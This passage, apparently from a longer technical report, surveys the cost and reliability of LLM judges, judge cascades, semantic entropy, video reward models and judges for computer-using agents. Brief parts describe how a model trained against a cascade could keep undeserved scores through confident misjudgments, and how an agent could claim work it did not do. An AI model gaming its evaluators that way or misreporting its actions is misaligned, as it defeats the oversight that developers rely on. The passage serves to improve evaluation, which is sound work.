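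The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because the accuracy loss measured on a small sample can understate the true loss. With about 100 labelled pairs, a developer could pick the threshold that sends the fewest pairs to the expensive judge while keeping the measured loss within two points. Li and colleagues estimate a 45% risk that the true loss would then exceed two points. Applying the limit to the upper 95% confidence bound on the loss cuts that risk to about 5% but sends more pairs to the expensive judge.

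### A guaranteed rate of agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this kind of caution into a formal guarantee. A developer sets a tolerated rate of disagreement α and an error level δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration examples, the method ensures that

P(the judge agrees with the human majority, given that it answers) ≥ 1 − α

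The judge answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ. To find λ, the developer collects several hundred examples with human labels and starts with a very strict threshold. Among the examples that pass it, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels and calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. The developer keeps lowering the threshold while this bound stays below the allowed rate α, and sets λ to the last threshold that meets this condition.

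Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 200 examples pass the threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the measured rate is 6% and the bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 15 disagreements, the measured rate is 7.5%, still below 10%, but the bound is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails.

The cascade sends each case to Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, stopping when a judge's confidence reaches its own threshold. If none does, the case gets no verdict. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade gave verdicts on 63% of the cases, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 with a threshold set from the measured agreement rate alone met it in only 54%.

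Measuring confidence can use up the savings. Jung and colleagues found that the judges' own probabilities were overconfident, so they prompted each judge several times with examples of different annotators' preferences and averaged the probabilities to measure confidence. With one such simulated annotator, the cascade cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With five, it cost 285% as much, and the share of cases with a verdict rose only from 61% to 63%.

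Like the intervals of Pan and colleagues, the guarantee depends on later cases resembling the calibration examples, so reinforcement learning can undermine it. It did hold when the calibration and test answers came from different models. But it covers only average agreement. If one trajectory in a thousand is bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99.9% of the time and meets almost any target while catching none of the bad ones. Cases without a verdict also still need a person or a better judge, which for long trajectories could easily cost more than all the automatic checks.

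### Dividing a fixed number of calls

LLM judges often give different scores when they assess the same answer twice. A developer can average several calls, and some answers need more calls than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, asked how to divide B calls among K answers so that the largest error in any average score is as small as possible. If the judge's scores for answer i have variance σᵢ², the best number of calls is

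nᵢ = B · σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)

The average of nᵢ scores has variance σᵢ²/nᵢ, so this rule makes every average equally precise. If two answers have scores with variances of 9 and 1 and the budget is ten calls, nine calls for the first and one for the second give both averages a standard error of 1. With five calls each, the standard errors are 1.34 and 0.45, and an equal split would need 18 calls to reduce the larger one to 1.

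In practice the developer doesn't know the variances, so the method begins with the same number of judge calls for every answer and uses the scores to estimate them. It then always calls the judge on the answer whose average score is least certain. It uses deliberately high estimates of the variances so that it doesn't neglect an answer whose first few scores happened to be close together.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers with two small judges and four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They report that it reaches the same worst error as equally divided calls with about half as many calls. In their results, 50,000 calls with this method did at least as well as 100,000 equally divided calls in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and somewhat worse in the other four. The method also needs many calls, since the equal calls at the start numbered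 20,164, about 20 per answer. With a less suitable caution setting, its advantage had nearly vanished by 50,000 calls.

Repeating a judge call adds proportionally less to the cost as the judged output gets longer, because the calls can share the cost of reading it. At Opus 5.5 prices, eight 1,000-token verdicts on a 500-token answer cost eight times as much as one. For a 200,000-token trajectory, one verdict costs $0.82 and eight cost $1.44 with caching. But averaging the verdicts reduces only the judge's random variation. If a judge consistently overrates confident answers, their average score will stay inflated however many calls are made.

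That may explain why variance is a poor signal for when to call a stronger judge. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judges pick the best of four answers to each of 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, with the models' reasoning mode turned off. The variance of a small model's scores predicted its mistakes only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.60). The table gives costs as multiples of the cost of asking GPT-5.4 once about each answer.

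| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one call | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| Small model first, with extra GPT-5.4 calls where its scores vary | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight calls | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average of eight calls, with a one-sentence criterion for each type of question | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Averaging eight calls to the small model was more accurate than the cascade and cost less. The cascade's accuracy was measured on only about 340 held-out questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Lail and Markham also point out that replacing one answer's score rarely changes which of the four answers wins. Eight calls to the small model cost about a quarter as much as eight to the large one, so even a perfect routing signal could have saved at most three quarters of the large model's cost. The best result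 came from one of the less expensive models, so a developer should check that the judge at the end of a cascade is more accurate than the one at the start.

### Stopping a panel early

When three judges decide by majority vote, the third matters only if the first two disagree. If they disagree on 15% of outputs, calling the third judge only then takes an average of 2.15 calls per output instead of 3 and always gives the same verdict. The disadvantage is delay, because the third judge can't start until the first two have finished.

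Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, decide in advance which judges are worth calling. The developer runs all candidate judges once on a labelled sample and measures how well their combined verdicts predict the correct label. The gain from adding judge j to a panel S is

g(j | S) = R(S) − R(S with j)

where R is the mean squared error of the prediction. The method adds the judge with the largest gain, recalculates the gains of the others, and stops when none exceeds a threshold, usually 0.005. A judge that merely duplicates the current panel gains nothing and stays out. The method then repeats the search within categories of examples, so a judge that helps only with, say, adversarial instructions gets only those. The developer must be able to identify the category without knowing the correct label.

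On LLMBar, a test with many deliberately misleading answers, the method called 3.5 of seven judges on average and was right 73.3% of the time, versus 66.9% for a panel of all seven. On Arena100K, a set of ordinary user preferences, it stopped after one judge and was slightly more accurate than the full panel. Zhu and colleagues also added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool. Their method ignored the copies. The error of a method that weights all judges by reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286, because it counted the same judgment five times.

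Full panels were still more accurate in some cases. On MATH-500, the best way of combining all five judges had an error of 0.054, compared with 0.068 for the method, which called 1.7 judges on average. On RewardBench, the error was 0.020 with seven judges and 0.029 with the smaller selection. The choice of specialists was also unstable. Across ten random splits of the LLMBar data, even the most frequent choices for a category appeared in only five or six splits. A developer would need a larger labelled sample before relying on these choices.

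### Confident mistakes

Cascades that use confidence to decide when to call a second judge depend on the first judge being uncertain when it is wrong. On RM-Bench pairs where the better answer was also written more elaborately, Jev was wrong on 1.5% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence. When the worse answer was more elaborate, that rose to 7.9%. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, the cascade would have matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on those pairs, but it would have sent 76% of them to Astra.

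For some tasks no confidence threshold helps. Li and colleagues asked Jev to detect hallucinations in general answers without any reference text. Its verdicts matched the human labels 53.5% of the time, but its confidence averaged 91% and was unrelated to whether a verdict was right. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same for Jev's grades of learners' essays, where a cascade that matched the best LLM judge cost 99.8% as much as using that judge for everything.

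The strong judge may also repeat the mistakes that are passed to it. As described earlier, LLM judges repeated most of the decision models' confident errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch replayed their data as cascades with lower-priced LLM judges as the second stage, none beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Cascades are better at saving money than at correcting errors. On most of the nine sets of judgments, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

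Training a model against a cascade makes the problem worse. The cascade calls the more accurate judge only when the first check is uncertain, so the easiest way for the model to keep an undeserved high score is to produce outputs that the first check gets wrong with high confidence.

A developer can look for such mistakes by sending a random sample of accepted cases to the strong judge. If 2% of accepted verdicts are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. Rare failures are much harder to find this way. In the base-rate example, only 70 of the 949,120 trajectories that pass the cheap check are bad. Sending 1% of those 949,120 to the strong judge would add about 16% to the bill, and the sample would contain fewer than one of the 70 bad trajectories on average.

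## How fast the cost grows for long text and video

Ensembles, probes and cascades all examine one finished output. A developer can also estimate uncertainty by generating the output several times and comparing the results. If a model gives the same answer ten times, its uncertainty is probably lower than if it gives ten different answers. This method needs no trained reward model, but each comparison requires another complete output, so the compute it uses depends directly on how much compute it takes to generate one.

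### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore sorts the answers into groups by meaning and measures how widely they scatter, as *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art* (2026) describes it, citing Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). If a share p_c of the answers falls into group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

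Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If eight agree and the other two share a different meaning, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten differ, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A language model usually sorts the answers by meaning, checking whether each of two answers implies the other.

The result measures consistency, not correctness. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it ten times gets an entropy of 0. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members share a mistake.

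Generating k more answers takes about as much compute as having k evaluators of the generator's size read the original, but providers charge more for output than for input. At Opus 5.5 rates, a 10,000-token report costs $0.20 to write and $0.04 for an evaluator to read, so ten more versions cost as much as 50 readings.

### Checking a long text claim by claim

Long texts also make the comparison itself less informative. Suppose a report makes 50 factual claims, and two versions of it agree on each claim with a probability of 95%, independently. They agree on all 50 only 8% of the time. Nearly every version then forms its own group, and the entropy stays near its maximum whether the report contains one doubtful claim or thirty.

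The usual remedy is to check the claims one at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. A language model splits the text into claims and, for each one, writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers those questions several times without seeing its earlier text. If the new answers agree with each other and with the claim, the claim has low entropy. Scoring each claim also lets the developer see which sentence to distrust, which a single score for the whole report can't do.

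The number of claims grows with the length of the text. The table assumes one claim for every 25 tokens of text. It also assumes 200 tokens of new text per claim, which covers the claim itself, two questions, three answers to each question, and the comparisons. The last two rows give the additional cost if the request to write questions for each claim includes the whole text for context.

| Step, at Opus 5.5 prices | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
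|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | $0.01 | $0.20 | $2 |
| One judge reading it | $0.002 | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| Ten further versions | $0.10 | $2 | $20 |
| New text for claim checks | $0.08 | $1.60 | $16 |
| Whole text in every request, cached | under $0.01 | $0.85 | $80 |
| Whole text in every request, not cached | $0.04 | $16 | $1,600 |

When each claim is checked with only a short passage for context, the cost of checking grows in proportion to the text's length and is about eight times the cost of writing the text. If every request includes the whole text, a text ten times as long has ten times as many claims and each request is ten times as long, so rereading costs a hundred times as much. Caching lowers the rereading cost by about 95%, but it still grows with the square of the length. A developer can avoid most of this cost by sending each claim with only the section it comes from.

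Splitting the text into claims also makes checking less accurate. A report can contain 400 true claims and still have a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, or a statement on page 30 that contradicts an assumption on page 2. Checks on separate claims can't find these faults, so a judge that reads the whole text remains useful. At $0.40 for 100,000 tokens, it is also the cheapest check in the table.

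### Repeated generation for video

Repeating the generation takes much more compute for video. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) needed about 30 minutes on one GPU for each 1280×720-pixel clip in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*. Ten more versions of one clip would take about five GPU-hours.

The comparison is also harder to interpret. Two videos can differ in almost every detail and both fit the prompt "a dog on a beach." *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art* studies this variation in videos that a text-to-video model generates from different random seeds. Its baselines include semantic entropy and directional concentration uncertainty, which turns each output into a direction in space and measures how tightly the directions cluster. The paper points out that both baselines reduce the whole sample to a single number, which can hide how the videos differ. In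 art, those differences may also reflect different interpretations rather than errors.

*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) introduces S-QUBED, a method that tries to separate variation caused by an ambiguous prompt from variation caused by the model's lack of knowledge. Only the second is a reason to distrust the video. The method treats the generator as a black box, so a customer can use it with a closed commercial model. The researchers also built a dataset of about 40,000 videos for testing such methods.

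A generator can instead learn to estimate its own confidence. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains one with proper scoring rules, loss functions that are lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. The method estimates uncertainty in the latent space and then maps it to pixels, so a viewer can see which parts of a frame the model may have hallucinated. The estimate comes with the video, without comparing ten versions. The theoretical guarantee covers only videos that resemble the training data, although the estimates also held up in the paper's tests on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers leave long videos to future work.

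### Scoring one clip

Most developers score a generated video with a reward model instead of comparing repeated versions. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which starts with a latent of random noise and removes some of the noise at each of several dozen steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Software picks some of the frames, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) produces a score from those frames and the prompt.

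A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280×720 pixels has about 224 million values, with three colour values per pixel. A typical encoder compresses the clip by a factor of four in time and eight in each spatial direction. It handles the opening frame separately and the other 80 in groups of four, so the latent has 21 frames of 160×90 positions. The table shows the clip at each stage of the process, assuming 16 channels per position and a vision-language model that uses 1,200 tokens per frame.

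| Form of the clip | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 81 × 1280 × 720 × 3 | 224 million values |
| Latent | 21 × 160 × 90 × 16 | 4.8 million values |
| Generator's tokens, after grouping positions 2×2 | 21 × 80 × 45 | 75,600 tokens |
| Vision-language model, all frames | 81 × 1,200 | 97,200 tokens |
| Vision-language model, ten frames | 10 × 1,200 | 12,000 tokens |

The latent is about 46 times smaller than the pixels, but this five-second clip still has as many tokens as a book. Mi's group used Wan2.1, an open-weight generator with 14 billion parameters, 40 layers and a width of 5,120. Every video token attends to all the others, not only to earlier ones, so the attention term in the cost formula for text doubles. One pass over the clip takes about 6.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, and attention accounts for 69% of them. The quadratic growth of attention therefore dominates the cost of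 a five-second clip, unlike that of a typical chat answer.

The generator also repeats the pass, so with 40 steps and two passes per step (one with the prompt and one without, to strengthen the prompt's influence), a clip takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. That fits the 30 minutes Mi and colleagues report if their GPU performed about 300 trillion operations per second.

Evaluating the video takes little compute compared with generating it. An evaluator with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations to process all 81 frames, which is 0.7% of what the generator used. For ten frames, it needs 0.04%. Five evaluators that process every frame would add less than 4% to the generator's compute, compared with 57% in the earlier example of a 500-token answer. Based on compute alone, an ensemble is easier to justify for video than for text.

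An evaluator that reads every frame still uses only about 0.7% of the compute for longer clips. A one-minute video at the same frame rate has about 11.5 times as many latent tokens. Each generator pass takes 94 times as much compute, and the evaluator needs about 91 times as much. Developers often make long videos in segments, which keeps the growth in compute closer to linear for both.

Decoding also adds little time. In the *LatSearch* tests (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a two-second clip at 832×480 pixels took 67.5 seconds to generate and 1.9 seconds to decode.

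### Why gradients through the decoder exhaust memory

Reward models become harder to use when developers need gradients as well as scores. In reward feedback learning, the gradient of the score is passed back to the generator and indicates how each part of the video should change. This is more informative than one number per clip, but the gradient has to pass back through everything between the latent and the score.

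Zhong, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Euphonium*, write the calculation out with the chain rule. If x is the partly denoised latent, x̂ the finished latent predicted from it, v = D(x̂) the decoded video and r the reward, then

∇ₓ r = (∂x̂/∂x)ᵀ · (∂D/∂x̂)ᵀ · ∇ᵥ r

The middle factor causes the problem. When a decoder only has to produce pixels, it can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. To compute the gradient, it must keep those results for the entire video. If one of its last layers has 96 channels at full resolution, that layer's output for the 81-frame clip takes up 14.3 gigabytes at two bytes per value. Six such layers would exceed the 80 gigabytes of a large GPU, even before counting the memory that the generator and the reward model need.

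Memory for this step grows in proportion to the number of frames and pixels, which is slower than the growth of attention compute. But extra compute only makes a calculation take longer, while a calculation that needs more memory than is available can't run unless the developer spreads it over several GPUs or discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed.

Zhong and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient instead of computing it directly. They changed the latent slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, scored both versions, and estimated the gradient from the difference. With one pair per step, the videos collapsed into blocks of noise. They estimate that the method would need ten or more pairs, which would mean decoding and scoring dozens of videos at every step.

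Reinforcement learning avoids the problem differently, by using only the scores. But it has to generate more videos, because it compares a group of them for each prompt. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a study of training with a vision-language model as critic, one step of reinforcement learning took 75 seconds on 16 GPUs, compared with 22.5 seconds for a step with a pixel-space reward gradient.

### Reward models that read latents

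A reward model that reads the latent needs no decoder, so the middle factor disappears. Mi and colleagues built theirs from the first eight of the generator's 40 layers, followed by a small attention module that condenses all the features into one vector and a three-layer head. They trained it on about 23,500 generated clips that annotators had labelled as having good or bad motion, adding random amounts of noise so that the model could also score unfinished videos.

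One pass through eight layers takes about a fifth of the compute of a full pass, or 0.25% of the compute needed to generate the clip. That is more than an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model needs for ten frames. The latent model's advantage is that it can fit the whole clip in memory. In the group's training runs, computing gradients through the decoder for all 81 frames ran out of memory. Decoding only the first frame took 55.5 gigabytes and 72.4 seconds per training step, while the latent model scored all 81 frames with 66.8 gigabytes and 51.1 seconds per step. Part of the time saved probably comes from stopping early, because the latent model can score a video at any stage of generation, while the pixel-space model needs an almost finished one.

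Quality also improved. On 100 test prompts, 22% of the original generator's videos showed substantial motion, compared with 38% after training on the first frame and 68% after training with the latent model. Human evaluators also preferred the results. But the pixel-space reward was an image model that scored only one frame, so it could not reward motion. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what fits in memory than of whether latents or pixels give better judgments.

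The latent model identified good and bad motion with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for VideoAlign, a pixel-space reward model built on a vision-language model. VideoAlign was not trained on this dataset, although the researchers chose its threshold to maximise its test score. On videos from two other generators, Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo, the latent model's accuracy fell to 74.4%, while a version trained on such videos reached 85.6%. A latent reward model is therefore less portable than a pixel-space one. Zhong and colleagues report the same limit for their model, because each generator family has its own latent space.

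Latent reward models can be extremely small. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distills them from pixel-space models by minimizing the squared difference between the latent model's score and the score the original model gives the decoded frames. The table shows memory use for one clip of 128 frames at 320×192 pixels.

| Reward model | Parameters | Memory for a score | Memory for a gradient |
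|---|---|---|---|
| Latent model, images only | 189,441 | 9.0 MB | 17.8 MB |
| Latent model, text and images | 763,009 | 15.5 MB | 26.3 MB |
| HPSv2 or PickScore, on pixels | 632 million | 5.9 GB | over 90 GB |

The gradient takes less than 1/3,000 as much memory with the latent model. When Ding replaced reinforcement learning on pixel scores with latent gradients, the total score on VBench, a standard test of video quality, rose from 81.3 to 82.0 with HPSv2 and fell from 81.8 to 81.7 with PickScore. The latent model made training by gradient possible on one GPU, but didn't clearly improve the result over reinforcement learning.

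Zhong and colleagues found that adding a reward computed on decoded video to a latent reward still improves results. They used a latent model to steer generation during training, which made each step 2.4% slower and raised peak memory by 8.5%. They then trained on the sum of two rewards, one from the latent model and one from a 1-billion-parameter vision-language model applied to the decoded video. The trained generator scored 54.2 on VBench-2.0, a harder successor to VBench, compared with 53.6 without the vision-language reward and 54.0 without the latent reward. The researchers suggest that the latent model misses fine visual detail.

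Using latents doesn't entirely remove the memory limit either. Zhong and colleagues ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte GPU when they used the latent reward gradient after training to steer the generation of 81 frames at 640×640 pixels. They trained the generator to imitate the steered results without the reward model.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Because a latent reward model can score unfinished videos, a developer can also use it to stop work on poor ones. Zhao and colleagues start six candidates for each prompt and score them after 10, 15 and 20 of 50 steps. Each candidate gets a weight

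πᵢ = exp(τ·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·rⱼ)

where rᵢ is its reward and τ sets how strongly the reward counts. The method draws six times at random with these weights and keeps every candidate that comes up at least once. If all six have the same reward, each survives a round with a probability of 67%. After the last round, only the candidate with the highest total weight continues to the end. Random drawing makes the method less dependent on a reward model that may be wrong, and it scored 0.4 points higher than simply keeping the best candidates.

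The table shows average times in seconds per video. Best-of-n selection with VideoReward and the evolutionary method EvoSearch both judge decoded videos.

| Method | Denoising | Decoding | Reward model | Total | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video, no search | 67.5 | 1.9 | – | 69.3 | 51.9 |
| VideoReward | 266.7 | 10.1 | 0.6 | 277.4 | 52.8 |
| EvoSearch | 756.7 | 32.0 | 1.9 | 790.6 | 55.0 |
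| LatSearch | 156.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 159.0 | 55.3 |

LatSearch is about five times as fast as EvoSearch at almost the same quality. About 95% of the time it saves comes from denoising fewer candidates, and the rest comes from decoding fewer. Zhao and colleagues used only one latent reward model, but because reward models take at most two seconds in any of these searches, a developer could run several at each checkpoint for a few seconds more. This could be worth the extra time if the models' disagreement led to better choices about which candidates to drop.

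LatSearch helped somewhat less on larger videos. It improved the score by 1.9 points for two-second clips, 1.2 for three seconds, 0.9 for four and 1.4 for five. At 1280×720 pixels, the improvement was 0.8 points.

### What ten frames can show

The alternative to reading latents is to keep the pixel-space judge and give it less input. *Diffusion-DRF* sends gradients from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model through the decoder into the generator. To fit this on 80-gigabyte GPUs, it uses only ten of a clip's 49 frames, at 512×288 pixels, follows the gradient through only the last four of 25 denoising steps, and replaces the original decoder with a lighter one that imitates it. In a test with two denoising steps, the lighter decoder cut peak memory from 81 to 63 gigabytes and changed the score by 0.3 points, about as much as changing the random seed does.

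The number of frames mattered much more. The generator scored 53.0 on VBench-2.0 before this training.

| Frames the critic sees | VBench-2.0 after training | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.8 | 62 GB |
| 4 | 51.5 | 65 GB |
| 6 | 52.2 | 68 GB |
| 8 | 54.8 | 71 GB |
| 10 | 55.4 | 75 GB |

Training with six frames or fewer made the generator worse than it was before. Using so few frames to save memory may therefore not only make the reward less precise but also push the generator in the wrong direction. Each additional frame takes about 1.6 gigabytes of memory. If that rate held, all 49 frames would need almost 140 gigabytes.

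Ten frames seem to be enough for these clips, since the critic's answers hardly changed with more. The researchers warn that in longer videos, sparse frames may miss actions with several stages or physical effects that appear after a delay. Sparse frames can also miss short faults, such as a hand that has six fingers for three frames, about a fifth of a second. Ten evenly spaced frames from an 81-frame clip are about nine frames apart, so they include this fault about one time in three. In a one-minute clip, ten frames are more than 100 frames apart and include it about 3% of the time. To keep the same coverage, the number of frames has to grow with the length of the video, which removes the saving in memory.

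Sampling also limits what an ensemble can contribute. If five judges all score the same ten frames, none of them can detect a fault that falls between those frames, so their agreement is not evidence that there is no such fault. Giving each judge a different ten frames would cover 50 of the 81 for the same compute. Almost any fault that lasts for three frames would then appear in at least one judge's sample, though averaging the scores could hide it. The judges might also disagree only because they scored different frames.

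### Several reward models on one video

None of these training or search methods treats disagreement between reward models as a measure of uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues come closest to an ensemble, with one reward model for latents and one for pixels, but they add the two rewards together. *Diffusion-DRF* gets several judgments from a single model by asking it five questions per video, covering whether the content matches the prompt, whether the motion is physically plausible and whether the picture is clean. Training on any one of these three topics alone left the generator worse than before (51.8 to 52.5 points), while training on any two improved it and training on all three gave the best result. Asking several questions can therefore make a reward harder to exploit, though one model's blind spots affect all its answers.

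A real ensemble of pixel-space models would need less additional memory than the figures for one model suggest. For k reward models that judge the same decoded video v = D(x̂), the gradient of their mean is

(∂D/∂x̂)ᵀ · (1/k) Σ ∇ᵥ rᵢ(v)

The gradient has to go back through the decoder only once, however many reward models the ensemble has. A developer can run the models one after another, add up their gradients at the pixels, and send the sum back through the decoder. Each extra model adds only its own running time and the storage for its parameters. The same method works for the minimum or a variance penalty, with the gradients weighted differently in the sum. A developer who has enough compute and memory to send one model's gradient through the decoder can probably use three or five models.

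Latent reward models need very few resources as ensemble members. Ten of Ding's text-and-image models would need about 260 megabytes for their gradients. But if all ten learn to reproduce the same pixel-space model, their disagreement can't show where that model is wrong. They would need to learn from different pixel-space models, such as HPSv2 for some members and PickScore for others, or from separate human labels. Members built from the generator's own layers, like those of Mi and colleagues, may miss the same flaws that the generator fails to avoid. Reading latents doesn't protect against overoptimization either, so Mi and colleagues alternated reward training with ordinary training on real videos to limit it.

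All the evidence on latent reward models and frame sampling comes from clips of a few seconds. Ding's clips have the most frames, 128, but their resolution is so low that they contain only about a tenth as many pixels as the 81-frame clip in the example. The compute needed for a video of several minutes can be calculated, but this evidence doesn't establish how accurate the reward models would be on one.

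## How fast the cost grows for agent trajectories

An agent that operates a computer usually leaves a screenshot for every step, so a developer who wants its work judged must choose, as with video, whether to show the judge all of them or a sample. Trajectories add two difficulties. First, later steps depend on earlier ones, so a click at step 140 may make sense only because of a setting the agent changed at step 12. Second, the record may lack some of the evidence, unlike a long report, which contains everything its author wrote. For example, an agent can write that it saved a file when nothing in the transcript shows whether the file on the server changed.

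### Four designs and what they read

The lightest design judges only the final state, such as the last screenshot or the files the agent left behind. The second judges the whole trajectory once, after the run has ended. The third judges every step while the agent is still working. In the fourth, the judge is itself an agent that opens files, queries databases or reruns tests before it decides.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the difference between the fourth design and the others into symbols. An ordinary judge J computes its verdict ŷ from the output x and whatever context C the developer supplies:

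ŷ = J(x, C)

If the decisive fact is in neither x nor C, the judge has to guess. An agentic judge works through a series of checks instead:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is what the judge has gathered before check t, π is its rule for choosing the next action aₜ, and oₜ is what that action returns. The function u adds the result to what the judge already has, and g turns the final state into a verdict after T checks. T can be fixed or can depend on what the judge finds, and if it depends on the findings, the developer doesn't know the cost in advance. Several judges that each score the same transcript and then vote don't count as an agentic judge under this definition, because none of them uses another's findings or obtains new evidence.

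The table gives the input price for one judge at Opus 5.5 rates with caching. It assumes that each step adds 1,000 tokens, the task description and final state take up 5,000 tokens, and the agentic judge makes 30 checks, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to its context.

| Design | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final state only | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Whole trajectory, once | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Every step | $4.98 | $67.92 |
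| 30 checks, starting from the final state | $0.53 | $0.53 |
| 30 checks, starting from the whole trajectory | $2.67 | $9.27 |

Judging every step costs almost 14 times as much when the run is four times as long, because the provider charges for the stored history again at each step. An agentic judge that starts from the final state can cost less than a single reading of the transcript, because its cost depends on how many checks it makes. But a longer run probably needs more checks, and the developer has to keep the agent's environment as it was when the run ended.

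### A plain judge for phone agents

A judge that reads more doesn't always give better verdicts. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 trajectories of agents carrying out tasks in 59 Android apps. Two to four people decided whether each run had succeeded, agreeing 88.4% of the time and settling the other cases by discussion. The researchers then tested six judging methods using five language models as judges.

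Five of the methods came from existing benchmarks. The sixth was a simple baseline that gives the model the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Each screenshot is shrunk to at most 600 pixels on its longer side. The table shows accuracy with two of the five models, and token use with GPT-5-mini where the study reports it.

| Method | What the judge reads | Tokens per run | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
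|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one screenshot | Last screenshot | about 1,000 | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and a text description of the screen's elements | – | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots in a sliding window, checked against a list of subgoals | 18,800 | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements and a summary of the steps | – | 82.8% | 87.2% |
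| AndroidArena | Mainly text: actions and screen elements | – | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 21,900 | 90.6% | 84.7% |
| Baseline, 48 screenshots | Actions and small screenshots | 3,500 | 90.8% | 86.0% |

With GPT-5-mini, SPA-Bench used six times as many tokens as the baseline for practically the same accuracy. The baseline was significantly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons with the five purpose-built methods, and significantly less accurate in none. The researchers also tested WebJudge, a three-stage pipeline for web agents, which used 20 times as many tokens as the baseline and scored 3.1 points lower.

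The last screenshot alone gave a fairly good verdict for about 1,000 tokens, and adding the other 47 raised accuracy by between two and seven points, depending on the model. Accuracy also depends on how a fixed number of pixels is divided among screenshots. Twelve screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution contain as many pixels as 192 at a sixty-fourth. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy was 90.3% for the 12 sharper screenshots and 86.7% for the 192 blurrier ones. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figures were 86.7% and 82.5%. Forty-eight screenshots at a sixteenth, which also contain the same number of pixels, came within a point of the 12 with both models.

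Using a fixed number of screenshots keeps the number of image tokens constant however long the run is. This suits a judge that only has to decide whether the agent succeeded, because evidence of success usually appears in the later screens. For a safety check, it has the same weakness as sparse video frames, since 48 screenshots cover only about one step in four of a 200-step run.

If a developer adds a second judge, using a different model seems more useful than using a different pipeline. The two A3 methods were the weakest, and once Wang and colleagues left them out, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11%. For two of the models, they also examined the trajectories that nearly every method got wrong. One model mostly rejected runs that had succeeded, while the other mostly accepted runs that had failed, so two such judges would often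 disagree on hard cases. Five baseline judges at 3,500 tokens each would use fewer tokens than a single SPA-Bench judge, although image token counts may differ for other models.

When the researchers used the judges' verdicts as rewards for reinforcement learning, the more accurate judges produced better agents. A judge that other researchers had fine-tuned on web trajectories was less accurate on phones than any of the six methods.

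### Labelling every step in one request

A verdict on a whole run gives little information about where the run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, splits 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. For every step of a run, a judge has to identify the subgoal the agent was working on and decide whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. This took human annotators 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total.

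The LLM judges read the entire trajectory in one request and label all the steps together. This avoids re-reading the history at each step, but it works only after the run has ended, so it can't prevent errors during the run. The average input was 144,566 tokens per task. The table shows some of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with scores out of 100. The step score is the average macro-F1 across the four kinds of label. Macro-F1 gives rare answers such as "not feasible" as much weight as common ones.

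| Judge | Steps | Feasibility only | Subgoals completed | Price for 305 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.4 | 91.6 | 95.6 | – |
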